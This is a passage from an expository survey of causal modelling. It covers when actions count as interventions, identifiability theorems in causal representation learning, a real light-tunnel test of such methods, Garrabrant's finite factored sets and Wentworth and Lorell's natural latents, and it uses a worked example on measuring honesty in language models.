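These disagreements matter less when rejecting a variable than when choosing one. These authors could all agree that total cholesterol is a poor variable for predicting heart disease when LDL and HDL are available, though they would not all agree that there must be a single best replacement.

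### The circular reading

Pearl's defence of obesity as a cause carries a risk. If a researcher can always blame a failed prediction on an imperfect action, no result counts against the model. Jørgensen and colleagues show how serious this problem is by separating four things that causal modellers often run together:

- the actions that people can take, and the data that result from each;
- the variables, which are calculated from those data;
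- a causal model of the variables;
- an interpretation, which is a rule for deciding which interventions in the model, if any, each action counts as.

A model is valid under an interpretation if its predictions are right for every action that counts as an intervention under that interpretation. The framework does not assume that the world works like a causal model.

They illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Omar does something that makes B always 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until he finds one that leaves A with its usual distribution, and she says this confirms her prediction.

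But Sofia would not have accepted any other result. Someone who thought that B causes A could use the same method. Given Omar's data, their model predicts that A will average 2.5 when B is set to 5, so they would reject any action if A had a different average afterward.

Sofia's rule counts an action as an intervention on B if the action gives B the intended distribution, leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, and creates no new dependencies. The rule sounds reasonable because it repeats the mathematical definition of an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its results match the model's prediction. Under this circular interpretation, every model that fits the observational data is valid, and no experiment can refute such a model.

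### Four reasonable requirements that lead to circularity

One might hope to avoid the problem with a better rule. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that a good interpretation would seem to meet:

- **D1:** If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2:** An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
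- **D3:** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
- **D4:** An action that creates dependencies the graph does not allow does not count as an intervention.

They prove that any interpretation that meets all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as some intervention d. Its results fit the graph by D4, so some intervention b in the model predicts them exactly, though b may have to alter every mechanism. If b is added to the list of interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. D2 then requires b and d to predict the same results, so d also predicts exactly what happened, and the model cannot have been wrong.

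To make a model testable, a researcher has to give up at least one requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues work out an option for each.

| Given up | What counts as an intervention | What can refute the model |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Only actions that make the chosen variables independent of their usual causes | An action that does this to some variables and only alters how others respond to their causes |
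| D2 | Any action that changes a variable's mechanism counts as an intervention on that variable, even if it changes others too | An action that changes several mechanisms at once |
| D3 | If no listed intervention matches exactly, the first partial match in a fixed order | A wrong prediction from that partial match |
| D4 | Actions that leave the other mechanisms alone, even if they create new dependencies | A new dependency, but only if the graph lacks an arrow between some pair of variables |

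They apply the first option to a continuous version of the cholesterol example. LDL and HDL are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a heart disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. In observational data, the score rises by 0.5 on average for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A model containing only the total and the score therefore predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the score by 0.5.

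Suppose a drug raises LDL by 1 and does not change HDL. The total then rises by 1 and the score by 2, but the model predicts that the score will rise by 0.5. If we give up D1, the drug counts as an intervention on the total, and the result refutes the model, even if the experimenter does not know that LDL exists. Under the circular interpretation, the drug does not count as an intervention on the total alone. A drug that raised LDL and HDL by 0.5 each would count, because it would raise the score by the predicted 0.5.

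### Going left or right

The first two options in the table can be too strict, because a large enough set of actions will often include one that refutes a useful model. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore consider another option, which gives up both D1 and D2. Under this option, only the simplest of the actions that qualify as interventions under the second option count as interventions.

The idea fits ordinary experimental practice. If a study pays people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week and they also start exercising hard, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking on heart health. Starting to smoke always changes other things too, such as taking breaks and carrying a lighter, but the simplest way to start smoking doesn't include taking up exercise.

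The result can depend on what "simple" means. Imagine six positions in a row, with 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1 and even positions give −1. Someone who usually picks a position at random gets +1 two-thirds of the time on the left and one-third on the right. A model with only two variables, side and reward, predicts the same chances when someone sets the side.

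| Which actions count | Chance of +1 after going left | Chance of +1 after going right | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions that end on the chosen side | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | No |
| The least specific (a random position on that side) | 2/3 | 1/3 | Yes |
| The shortest walk (to position 2 or 5) | 0 | 1 | No |

In the second row, simplicity means how evenly an action spreads its probability over the positions. In the third, it depends on the number of steps from the starting point, which is two steps from positions 2 and 5 and three from the others. The model, the data and the available actions are the same in every row. Yet someone who follows the model's advice to go left and takes the shortest walk always gets −1, while the shortest walk to the right always gives +1.

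Jørgensen and colleagues say that the measure of simplicity should come from outside the model, since otherwise the circularity could return. Here a researcher could also replace side with position, which has a definite effect on the reward. That removes the need for a ranking, but the researcher can then no longer use the model to answer "left or right?" without specifying how a person would choose a position.

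### Making a language model more honest

Jørgensen and colleagues give honesty in language models as an example of this problem. A developer could try to increase honesty through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, or through constitutional AI, which uses feedback that an AI system gives based on written principles. Researchers in established sciences often share a sense of which procedures count as the same intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that no such shared intuition exists here, so a causal theory of model behaviour has to specify which procedures count and how they may affect the model's other attributes.

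The check shows what can go wrong. Suppose a developer measures honesty as the share of 100 test questions on which the model says nothing false. At first, the model answers 70 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, so it scores 70%. Two training procedures both raise the score to 90%:

| | Correct | Declined | Incorrect | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% |
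| After procedure 1 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| After procedure 2 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90% |

If the outcome is the number of correct answers users get, the first procedure raises it by 20 and the second lowers it by 10. "Raising honesty to 90%" therefore has no definite effect on this outcome, just as setting total cholesterol to medium had no definite effect on heart disease. The developer could split the score into how often the model declines and how often it is wrong when it answers. These are better variables than the numbers of declined and incorrect answers, which can't add up to more than 100 and so constrain each other.

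Someone might object that the first procedure made the model more knowledgeable, not more honest. This is a disagreement of Dong's second kind, about what the variable is. The developer might then define honesty as whether the model's statements match its beliefs, which is closer to the ordinary meaning but harder to measure. A result about the test score does not establish a claim about this kind of honesty.

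Dong's third kind of problem can also occur. Suppose that training on human preferences also makes the model more agreeable, and that users trust agreeable models more. A rise in trust would then not show that honesty increases trust. The developer could keep honesty as a variable but would need to measure agreeableness and allow for its effect.

The developer should also decide which procedures count before seeing the results, to avoid repeating Sofia's mistake. If training is supposed to increase users' trust in the model but reduces it, someone can always say that the procedure made the model evasive and so did not really change its honesty. That may be right, but the result tests the claim only if the developer had already said how much evasiveness would disqualify a procedure.

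Ranking the procedures by simplicity would require a similar decision. The simplest procedure may not be the one that changes the model's other behaviour least, and the two could affect trust differently. Jørgensen and colleagues add that language models increasingly propose experiments for human scientists to carry out, and then judge the results. They see less reason to expect a human and a language model to share unstated conventions about what changing one variable alone means.

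## What identifiability theorems establish about the variables

In the examples so far, a person picked the variables and then asked what would happen if one of them changed. Causal representation learning tries to get the variables from data instead. It starts from measurements that make poor causal variables, such as the pixels of an image or the activations of a neural network, and looks for a smaller number of hidden causal variables that could have produced them. Researchers still have to make assumptions, because the data alone don't determine the hidden variables. Identifiability theorems specify which assumptions are needed and how much ambiguity remains.

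### Latent variables and mixing functions

The usual set-up has latent variables Z, which follow an unknown causal model, and an unknown mixing function f that maps them to the observed data, X = f(Z). Most theorems assume that different latent states always produce different data. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of microscope images of cells treated with different drugs. A drug acts on latent features of the cell that show up across many pixels, so intervening on a single pixel is generally not meaningful.

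Observing X is not enough to recover Z, even when f is linear. Suppose two sensors read X₁ = 5Z₁ and X₂ = 5Z₁ + 5Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the latent variables:

- W₁ = 0.6Z₁ + 0.8Z₂
- W₂ = −0.8Z₁ + 0.6Z₂

W₁ and W₂ are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the same readings are X₁ = 3W₁ − 4W₂ and X₂ = 7W₁ − W₂. Under both accounts, the readings have variances of 25 and 50 and a covariance of 25. Together with the means, these numbers fix the whole distribution, so more data would only make our estimates of them more precise. Rotating the variables by any other angle gives another account that fits equally well. Yet the accounts differ on the effects of interventions, because changing Z₁ alone changes both W₁ and W₂.

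If the latent variables are independent but not normal, rotating them generally makes them dependent. Independent component analysis uses this to recover the variables up to order and scale when the mixing is linear. When the mixing can be nonlinear, independence and non-normality are not enough to identify them. One can convert each latent variable separately into a normal one, rotate the results and convert them back. The new variables are also independent, and a different nonlinear f can produce the same data from them.

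Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent latent variables are not identifiable under arbitrary nonlinear mixing. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that this is the easier version of the problem, because the latent variables have no causal relations to discover. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for machine-learning methods that try to separate the factors behind unlabelled data such as images. Without assumptions about the models and the data, no such method is guaranteed to find the right factors.

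Identifiability is therefore always relative to a class of models. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, calls a causal quantity identified if every model in the class that produces the observed distribution gives it the same value. In Ni's example, which has no mixing, X causes Y with coefficient b and Y causes W with coefficient c, so the effect of X on W is bc. If the noise is normal, the data also fit two other graphs, in which this effect is 0. If the class contains only models with non-normal noise, the data identify the effect as bc.

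### How interventions break the tie

Researchers can get more information by collecting data under several conditions, called environments. In many theorems, each environment comes from an intervention on one latent variable. A "perfect" intervention makes the variable independent of its usual causes, while a "soft" one may only change how it depends on them.

An example from Jørgensen and colleagues has two latent variables, A and B, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A causes B, and their correlation is 0.5. Suppose two sensors read X₁ = A + B and X₂ = A − B, but the researcher does not know these formulas. Action 1 is a perfect intervention on A that raises its mean to 1. Action 2 is a perfect intervention on B that makes it independent of A and raises its mean to 1. Both variables keep a variance of 1 throughout.

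| Data | Mean of A | Mean of B | Correlation of A and B | Mean of X₁ | Mean of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both actions change both sensor readings, X₁ and X₂. If each action changed the mechanism of only one causal variable, the readings cannot themselves be causal variables that are unrelated to each other, even though they are independent in the ordinary data.

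The researcher can then find the right variables as follows:

1. For each pair of readings, compare how common it is after action 1 with how common it is in the ordinary data. The mixing function affects both frequencies in the same way, so it cancels out of the ratio, and only the mechanism that the action changed still matters. Here the ratio is exp(A − 0.5), which depends on the readings only through X₁ + X₂.
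2. Do the same for action 2. This ratio depends on two separate combinations of the readings, because the old mechanism for B involved A as well as B.
3. Conclude that action 1 changed a variable with no latent causes, and that this variable is X₁ + X₂, up to scale. (It equals 2A.)
4. Look for the combination of readings that is independent of X₁ + X₂ after action 2, since a perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. The only one, up to scale, is X₁ − X₂, which equals 2B.

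Squires and colleagues (2023) proved that, in linear causal models with linear mixing, observational data and one perfect intervention on each latent variable identify the variables and the graph up to order and scale, even if the researcher does not know which variable each intervention changed. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) describes the "rank-one fingerprint" that such interventions leave in the data, which proofs of this kind use to find the variables with no latent causes. It also cites a lower bound from Squires and colleagues, under which the number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of variables if each intervention changes only one variable.

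The interventions broke the tie only under the assumption that each one changed a single variable, so the choice of variables depends on an assumption about the interventions. If they had changed A + B and A − B one at a time, the same kind of reasoning would have identified those as the causal variables. Similarly, for Spirtes's two particles, a theorem of this kind recovers the positions if each intervention moves one particle, and the mixtures C and D if each intervention changes one mixture.

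The assumption that an action changes the mechanism of only one latent variable is easier to defend for some actions than for others. A researcher could treat a language model's activations before and after several fine-tuning runs as data from several environments. To apply the theorem, the researcher would have to assume that each run changed the mechanism of only one latent variable, such as honesty.

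### Weaker assumptions

Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the causal model and the mixing be linear. Two latent variables can be identified from observational data and one perfect intervention on each, as long as the distributions are not finely tuned to each other. For more variables, their theorem assumes two different perfect interventions on each variable, and that the researcher knows which pairs of environments intervene on the same variable. Ng and colleagues prove that knowing these pairs amounts to knowing the target of each intervention, up to relabeling the variables.

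The data then narrow the answer to an equivalence class, a set of answers that more data of the same kind could not distinguish. Two answers are in the same class if one can be turned into the other by reordering the variables, relabelling the graph to match, and applying a smooth, invertible function to each variable separately.

Soft interventions leave more ambiguity than perfect ones. In the example with A and B, B′ = B + cA can take the place of B for any nonzero number c. Like B, B′ is a multiple of A plus B's noise, so a soft intervention on B is also a soft intervention on B′, and an intervention on A does not change the mechanism of B′. A perfect intervention on B rules out B′, because action 2 makes B independent of A but leaves B′ dependent on A.

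Even the existence of the arrow can be uncertain. If c is −0.5, B′ is B's noise, which is independent of A. If the soft intervention on B changes only the variance of this noise, all the data fit a model with no arrow between the two latent variables, much as the noisy copy had an arrow when described by A and B but none when described by A and D. Theorems for soft interventions have to exclude this case. According to Ng and colleagues' comparison of published results, soft interventions in Squires and colleagues' linear setting still identify which variables influence which, directly or indirectly, but can leave each variable mixed with its ancestors in the graph.

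Two recent results allow interventions that change several unknown variables at once. In one, Lee and colleagues assume a linear causal model, linear mixing and interventions that fix their targets at a constant. For any two latent variables, they also require one environment that changes the first but not the second, and another that changes the second but not the first. The number of environments needed then grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. Four environments are enough for six variables if each variable is a target in a different pair of environments, and ten are enough for 252.

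Their proof uses the fact that a fixed variable contributes no variation to the data. The method identifies which variables are fixed in each environment by comparing the directions of variation that remain in different combinations of environments. It also needs data from two noise settings, and the noise must change between them by a different ratio for each variable. Most theorems assume that the researcher knows each environment's distribution exactly, but Lee and colleagues' paper also gives guarantees for finite samples.

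Ng and colleagues allow soft interventions on several unknown variables and any smooth, invertible mixing. For their main result, they assume that each latent variable is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and that the environments differ in enough independent ways. Even two variables joined by an arrow require at least eight environments, compared with three in the example above.

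Under these conditions the data identify the full graph, but an inferred variable can be mixed with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes it shares with every variable it directly affects. Suppose a researcher had to infer the variables of the school example from raw records. Encouragement directly affects both homework and the score, and homework affects only the score, so encouragement is a surrounding parent of homework. The score affects nothing, so both of its direct causes are surrounding parents. If encouragement affected the score only through homework, the inferred homework variable would be unmixed.

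Some theorems guarantee only that groups of variables can be separated from each other. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call this block-level identifiability and describe it as weaker but often more realistic. Each learned block is an invertible function of one true block, but the variables inside it can be mixed in any way. One method with this guarantee compares several views of the same scene, such as a photograph and a set of sensor readings, and recovers, as a block, the latent variables that affect every view.

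| Causal model and mixing | Data | Recovered | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | One perfect intervention per variable | Variables and graph | Order and scale |
| Both linear | One soft intervention per variable | Direct or indirect influence | Mixing with ancestors |
| Both unrestricted, apart from technical conditions | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | Variables and graph | Order and a separate rescaling of each variable |
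| Both linear | A few perfect interventions on several unknown variables | Variables, graph and targets | Order and scale |
| Functions plus normal noise; any smooth, invertible mixing | Many varied environments, with unknown targets | Graph | Order, rescaling and mixing with surrounding parents |
| Almost any smooth distribution; one invertible mixing function per view | Several views of the same scene | The block of shared variables | Any invertible change inside the block |

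### Which verdicts survive each ambiguity

If only the order and scale of the variables are ambiguous, the structure of the causal graph is unaffected, and so are conclusions about whether one variable influences another. But the recovered variables have no names, so researchers have to infer from a variable's behaviour whether it represents, say, honesty or agreeableness. The variables also have no units, so comparing two causes by their effect per unit is meaningless. Even the direction of an effect can change, because the scale can be negative. If the recovered score variable is reversed, for example, encouragement that raises scores may appear to lower them.

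Mixing with ancestors is more serious. A claim that one variable influences another still holds, but not a claim that it does so directly.

Mixing a variable with its surrounding parents preserves the graph but changes the coefficients. In the school example, the score is Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U₃, where X is encouragement and H is homework. Suppose the score is known and the method recovers H′ = H + 2X instead of homework. The equation becomes Y = −0.1X + 0.4H′ + U₃. Encouragement now appears to lower scores directly, because raising encouragement while holding H′ fixed requires reducing homework. The total effect of encouragement is still 0.9, since −0.1 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.9. With encouragement held fixed, raising H′ by 1 raises homework by 1, so the effect on the score is still 0.4.

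When a method recovers a block of variables only as a whole, claims about the block as a unit still hold. For example, a researcher who recovers encouragement and homework only as a block can predict the score from the state of the block, but cannot tell which of the two affected the score.

### Predictions about new actions

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that even if a theorem's assumptions hold and the researcher has recovered the latent variables perfectly, the resulting model can still give wrong predictions about actions that were not in the data. They extend the example with A and B by adding a third action that raises the means of both variables to 1 without changing their variances or correlation.

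Action 3 gives A exactly the same distribution as action 1 did. If any action that changes a variable's mechanism counts as an intervention on that variable, even when it also changes others, then actions 1 and 3 count as the same intervention on A. The model predicts that the mean of B will be 0.5, but the actual mean is 1. The theorem restricted only the actions that the researcher used for learning.

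With the two sensors described earlier, action 3 raises the mean of X₁ from 0 to 2 and leaves X₂ unchanged. The first two actions ruled out the model that treats the readings as two unconnected variables, but that model would correctly predict this result as an intervention on X₁ alone. If the researcher had seen action 3 first, they would have had no evidence against that model at that point.

Someone who believes that A → B is the true latent model could reply that action 3 intervened on both A and B, and that the model is right about interventions on both. This reply is consistent, but it helps with prediction only if the researcher knows beforehand which variables a new action will change. If they learn this only from the result, they repeat Sofia's mistake of accepting an action as an intervention only when the prediction succeeds.

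Jørgensen and colleagues prove a version of the reply that avoids this. If every possible action, not only those in the data, changes the mechanism of a single latent variable, then the predictions of the model and of every other model in von Kügelgen and colleagues' equivalence class are valid under the rule above. They conclude that there is no more reason to call one model in the class the true one than any other. The condition is demanding because it covers actions nobody has tried yet.

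The data used for learning can also violate the single-variable assumption undetectably. In another of their examples, two bits each equal 1 half the time and agree 60% of the time. By stipulation, the first bit causes the second. Every available action changes both mechanisms. One sets the second bit to 1 and makes the first bit 1 with probability 0.6. Another sets the first bit to 1 and makes the second bit 1 with probability 0.5.

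A model in which the second bit causes the first describes each of these actions as an intervention on one bit and predicts all the results correctly. A researcher who assumed single-variable interventions would therefore get the causal direction backwards. The actions are finely tuned to produce this reversal. Some researchers have proposed that real causal systems lack such tuning, which would recover the original direction but is a further assumption. For someone who can only take these actions, the reversed model is more useful.

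In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the step from observed to unseen conditions as a separate mathematical problem, which they call extrapolation. Like the procedure with A and B, their analysis compares how likely each latent state is under a given condition with how likely it is under a baseline. Under the paper's assumptions, if two models agree on all the observed conditions, some translation between their latent variables preserves the logarithm of the ratio between these two likelihoods for each of those conditions. The models also agree on a new condition if and only if the same translation preserves the log ratio for that condition.

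For example, suppose a researcher has data on patients who took drug A, patients who took drug B, and patients who took neither. If the class contains only models in which the two drugs' contributions to the logarithm add up, a translation that preserves each contribution also preserves their sum. All the models that fit the data then make the same prediction for patients who take both drugs. If the class also includes models in which the drugs interact, two models can fit all three data sets and still predict different results for the combination. If the drugs really do interact but the class excludes interactions, all the models that fit will make the same wrong prediction.

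### A test on a real physical system

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on artificial data generated to match each method's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a light tunnel, a box with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. The five latent variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters set all five, so they know the true values.

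The data contain enough information to recover the variables. The filters dim the light according to the angle between them, and reflections off their frames reveal each filter's angle separately. An ordinary neural network trained with the variables' true values could reliably predict all five from new images.

Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. The first, by Buchholz and colleagues, assumes a linear causal model, nonlinear mixing without noise, and one intervention per variable. Gamella and colleagues sampled the inputs from a linear causal model and took 10,000 images in each of six environments. They scored the result by the average correlation between each true variable and its recovered counterpart, where 1 is perfect. They also ran the method again with a simple noise-free simulator in place of the tunnel.

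| | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the true variables | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Average number of errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |

On the real images, five runs from different random starting points also gave very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. The light source flickers, the camera adds its own noise, and the relative strength of the two depends on the filter angles. This violates the theorem's assumption of noise-free mixing, and the method was very sensitive to the violation.

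The second method compares different views of the tunnel. It recovered the three colours from the camera images and a set of light sensors. It failed to recover the filter angles from the images and an angle sensor, although the sensor's reading is almost a copy of the angle. The third method uses a time series and a record of which variable changed at each step. Its recovered variables explained on average about 9% of the variation in the corresponding true variables, and 12% on simulated data.

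These two methods did about equally badly on simulated images, so the noise cannot be the main explanation. A theorem usually shows that the best solution to a training problem, given unlimited data, has the right variables, but not that training will find that solution. Gamella and colleagues searched over many training settings and consulted the creators of the first two methods, but could not rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped.

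The experimenters chose the causal relations among the inputs, so the test checks only the assumptions about mixing and cannot show whether real latent variables follow such models. Gamella and colleagues also warn that success would have been less informative than failure, since a method that works in a light tunnel could still fail elsewhere.

### Later tests on simulated systems

*CausalVerse* (2025) provides simulated scenes with more complicated physics, including a ball on a slope with seven latent variables. Li and colleagues used this benchmark to test causal constraints combined with different training tasks, such as reconstructing an image or predicting a hidden part of it. The benefit of the constraints depended strongly on the training task, which identifiability theorems generally do not specify.

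*Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2026) proves that r + 2 suitably varied environments identify r latent variables, up to order, scale and a constant shift. The paper also tests a method based on this theorem, using simulated systems from several areas of physics. For a damped spring, the method had to recover the stiffness and the damping from the spring's motion. The average correlation with the true values was 0.895 in the varied environments and 0.708 in the baseline data. For a ball hitting a rotating rod, the average correlations were 0.810 and 0.746.

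In the baseline data, scores were higher, between 0.88 and 0.99, for three kinds of magnet and a model from quantum physics. This range includes results for sizes of the quantum system that were not in the training data. But each of these systems had only one latent variable, so the method could not mix it with another. Duffy and colleagues also designed the environments to fit the theorem, and their method recovers variables without a causal graph between them.

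## Inferring causal order without a given set of variables

The theorems on latent variables rely on interventions and assumptions about which variables each intervention changes. Two proposals from AI alignment theory use only the probabilities of observations, without starting from a list of causal variables. Finite factored sets are a way to infer which variables come before others. Natural latents are latent variables that can be worked out from any other adequate explanation of the same data.

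### Garrabrant's objection to Pearl

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced finite factored sets in the 2021 MIRI talk *Finite Factored Sets*. Pearl's method can infer causal relations from the joint probabilities of a collection of variables, but somebody must first decide how to divide the world into those variables. Garrabrant says that when people describe the method, the words "given a collection of variables" are "hiding a lot of the work". *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and bases all further reasoning on the wrong variables.

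Causal graphs cope badly with variables that are exact functions of others. This makes it hard to avoid the decision by giving a discovery algorithm every variable that could be defined on the data, since many of them are such functions. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a list of numbers, their mean, and a noisy measurement of the mean. Once either the list or the mean is known, the other gives no further information about the measurement, yet the two together do give information about it. No causal graph implies exactly this pattern, so the Markov and faithfulness conditions can't both hold.

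### Partitions, factorizations and histories

Garrabrant starts from a finite set of possible outcomes. A partition divides these outcomes into groups so that each outcome is in exactly one group. Every variable corresponds to a partition that groups outcomes by the variable's value.

A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that choosing one group from each partition always leaves exactly one outcome. In other words, it is a set of questions that together identify the outcome, and every combination of answers is possible. Two bits have four possible outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let A be the first bit, B the second, and D whether they differ. The four factorizations are:

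| Factorization | Groups |
|---|---|
| The whole outcome, as a single question | {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} |
| A and B | {00, 01}, {10, 11} and {00, 10}, {01, 11} |
| A and D | {00, 01}, {10, 11} and {00, 11}, {01, 10} |
| B and D | {00, 10}, {01, 11} and {00, 11}, {01, 10} |

The last three are the descriptions of the noisy copy, in which A was the sent bit and B the received bit. Three bits already give 1,681 factorizations.

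A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. The partitions in the factorization are its factors, which Garrabrant treats as independent sources of randomness. Three definitions follow:

- The **history** of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.
- Two variables are **orthogonal** if their histories have no factor in common.
- One variable is **before** another if its history is part of the other's history and the other's history contains at least one more factor.

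If the factors are A and D, the history of A contains only A and the history of D contains only D, so A and D are orthogonal. Determining B requires both factors, so its history contains both, and A and D are each before B.

Orthogonality can also be conditional on a third variable. The conditional definition is more complicated because new information can link factors. For example, suppose the factors are two independent coin flips. If we learn that the results match, we can infer either one from the other. Given that information, the history of either flip includes both flips.

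The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets is that two variables are orthogonal given a third if and only if they are independent given the third in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. A researcher who observes an independence can therefore infer orthogonality, unless the independence is a coincidence that would disappear if the factors had slightly different probabilities.

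### Putting two bits in order

If two bits are dependent, the Markov and faithfulness conditions give no information about which one causes the other. Garrabrant asks a further question, whether A is independent of D. If it is, and D is not constant, then A is before B. The proof has four steps:

1. B and D together determine A, so every factor in A's history is in the history of B or D.
2. A and D are orthogonal, so none of A's factors are in D's history. They must all be in B's.
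3. A and B together determine D, so by the same reasoning all of D's factors are in B's history.
4. D is not constant, so it has at least one factor. This factor is in B's history but not in A's, so A is before B.

The proof also covers cases where the four outcomes are a coarse record of a much larger factored set. The conclusion holds for every larger set that fits the two facts about A and D.

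In the noisy copy, the method correctly places the sent bit before the received bit when the sent bit is 1 with probability 0.3. MIRI applies the same argument to a version of Goodman's puzzle. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and it is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Because colour is independent of number, both come before "grue", which makes "grue" the derived concept in a precise sense. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an earlier discovery method used this kind of independence, but only for two binary variables.

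Factored sets also give a test of whether an intervention is well defined. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if its value fixes every factor in its history. With A and D as factors, the sent bit passes but the received bit does not, because one could change the received bit by changing either the sent bit or whether an error occurs. A variable passes a weaker version of the test if such differences don't matter to a given outcome, so total cholesterol can again pass for one disease and fail for another.

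### Coincidences and other objections

Suppose all four outcomes have probability 1/4. A is independent of D, so the method infers that A is before B. But B is also independent of D, so it also infers that B is before A. No factored set can satisfy both, so the method gives no answer. Garrabrant calls this a "major obstacle" to using factored sets on the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to logical statements, where such distributions would be common.

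The same contradiction can arise even when the four outcomes are not equally likely. It arises for the noisy copy when the sent bit is 1 half the time, and for any other two yes-or-no questions that each have the answer "yes" half the time, such as whether a child is above the median height and whether the child is above the median age.

One reply is that these coincidences require exact probabilities. If two coins are fair, the first is independent of whether they differ, but not if the second lands heads 51% of the time. In the interview *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021), Garrabrant acknowledged that this reply does not cover people who assign a probability of one half because they have no reason to favour either answer. Filan pointed out that computers raise the same problem, because every probability a computer can output is among the exceptions the theory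 ignores. Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to the model, such as swapping heads and tails, to account for the extra independencies. The fundamental theorem would then no longer hold in its present form.

Another objection is that the method relies on independencies, which are often absent. If the channel garbles 10% of zeros but 20% of ones, and the sent bit is still 1 with probability 0.3, no two of A, B and D are independent. The sent bit still causes the received bit, but the proof no longer has the independence it requires. Garrabrant's paper suggests that probabilities might sometimes reveal an order without any independencies, but it does not develop a method for finding one.

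It is also unclear whether "before" matches what people mean by causation. Suppose ten envelopes contain independent random numbers. Bob opens them all and tells Alice three of the numbers. Her knowledge depends on three factors and his depends on all ten, so her knowledge is "before" his, even though she got it from him. The order would be the same if she had opened three envelopes herself.

Garrabrant told Filan that there is nothing real about a variable beyond its information content. If one variable is an exact copy of another, it makes no sense to ask which one influences a third. This is enough to predict what Alice knows, but not what would happen if someone lied to Bob. To predict that, the modeller would have to add a factor for the lie and specify whether it reaches Alice.

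### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but use different latent variables to do so. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. The question matters partly because an AI system might make the same predictions as people while using different concepts internally.

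They assume that the agents agree on a way to divide the data into parts, here X₁ and X₂. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Measuring either of two distant regions gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the particles in one region give almost no information about those in the other.

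The main theorem is that any redundant latent variable is a function of any latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ both contain the redundant variable, so it is part of the information they share, and the mediator accounts for all of that information. Therefore, if Alice's variable is natural and Bob's mediates, she can be sure that hers is a function of his.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice's variable also mediates between X₁ and X₂, it must be a natural latent to give this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

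### How errors add up

An exact natural latent requires a feature that each part reveals with certainty, which is rare in practice. The theorem therefore allows for errors, measured in bits. The mediation error, ε₁, is how far the parts X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given Bob's variable. The redundancy error, ε₂, is the average uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing only one part, using whichever part leaves more. Someone who knows Bob's variable has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

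For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. X₁ and X₂ are two batches of flips, and Alice's latent variable is which kind of coin it is. This variable mediates exactly. At first she has one bit of uncertainty about it, and a batch of flips removes some of that. If Bob's variable also mediates exactly, the limits are:

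| Flips per batch | Uncertainty after one batch (ε₂) | Most that can remain given Bob's variable (2ε₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
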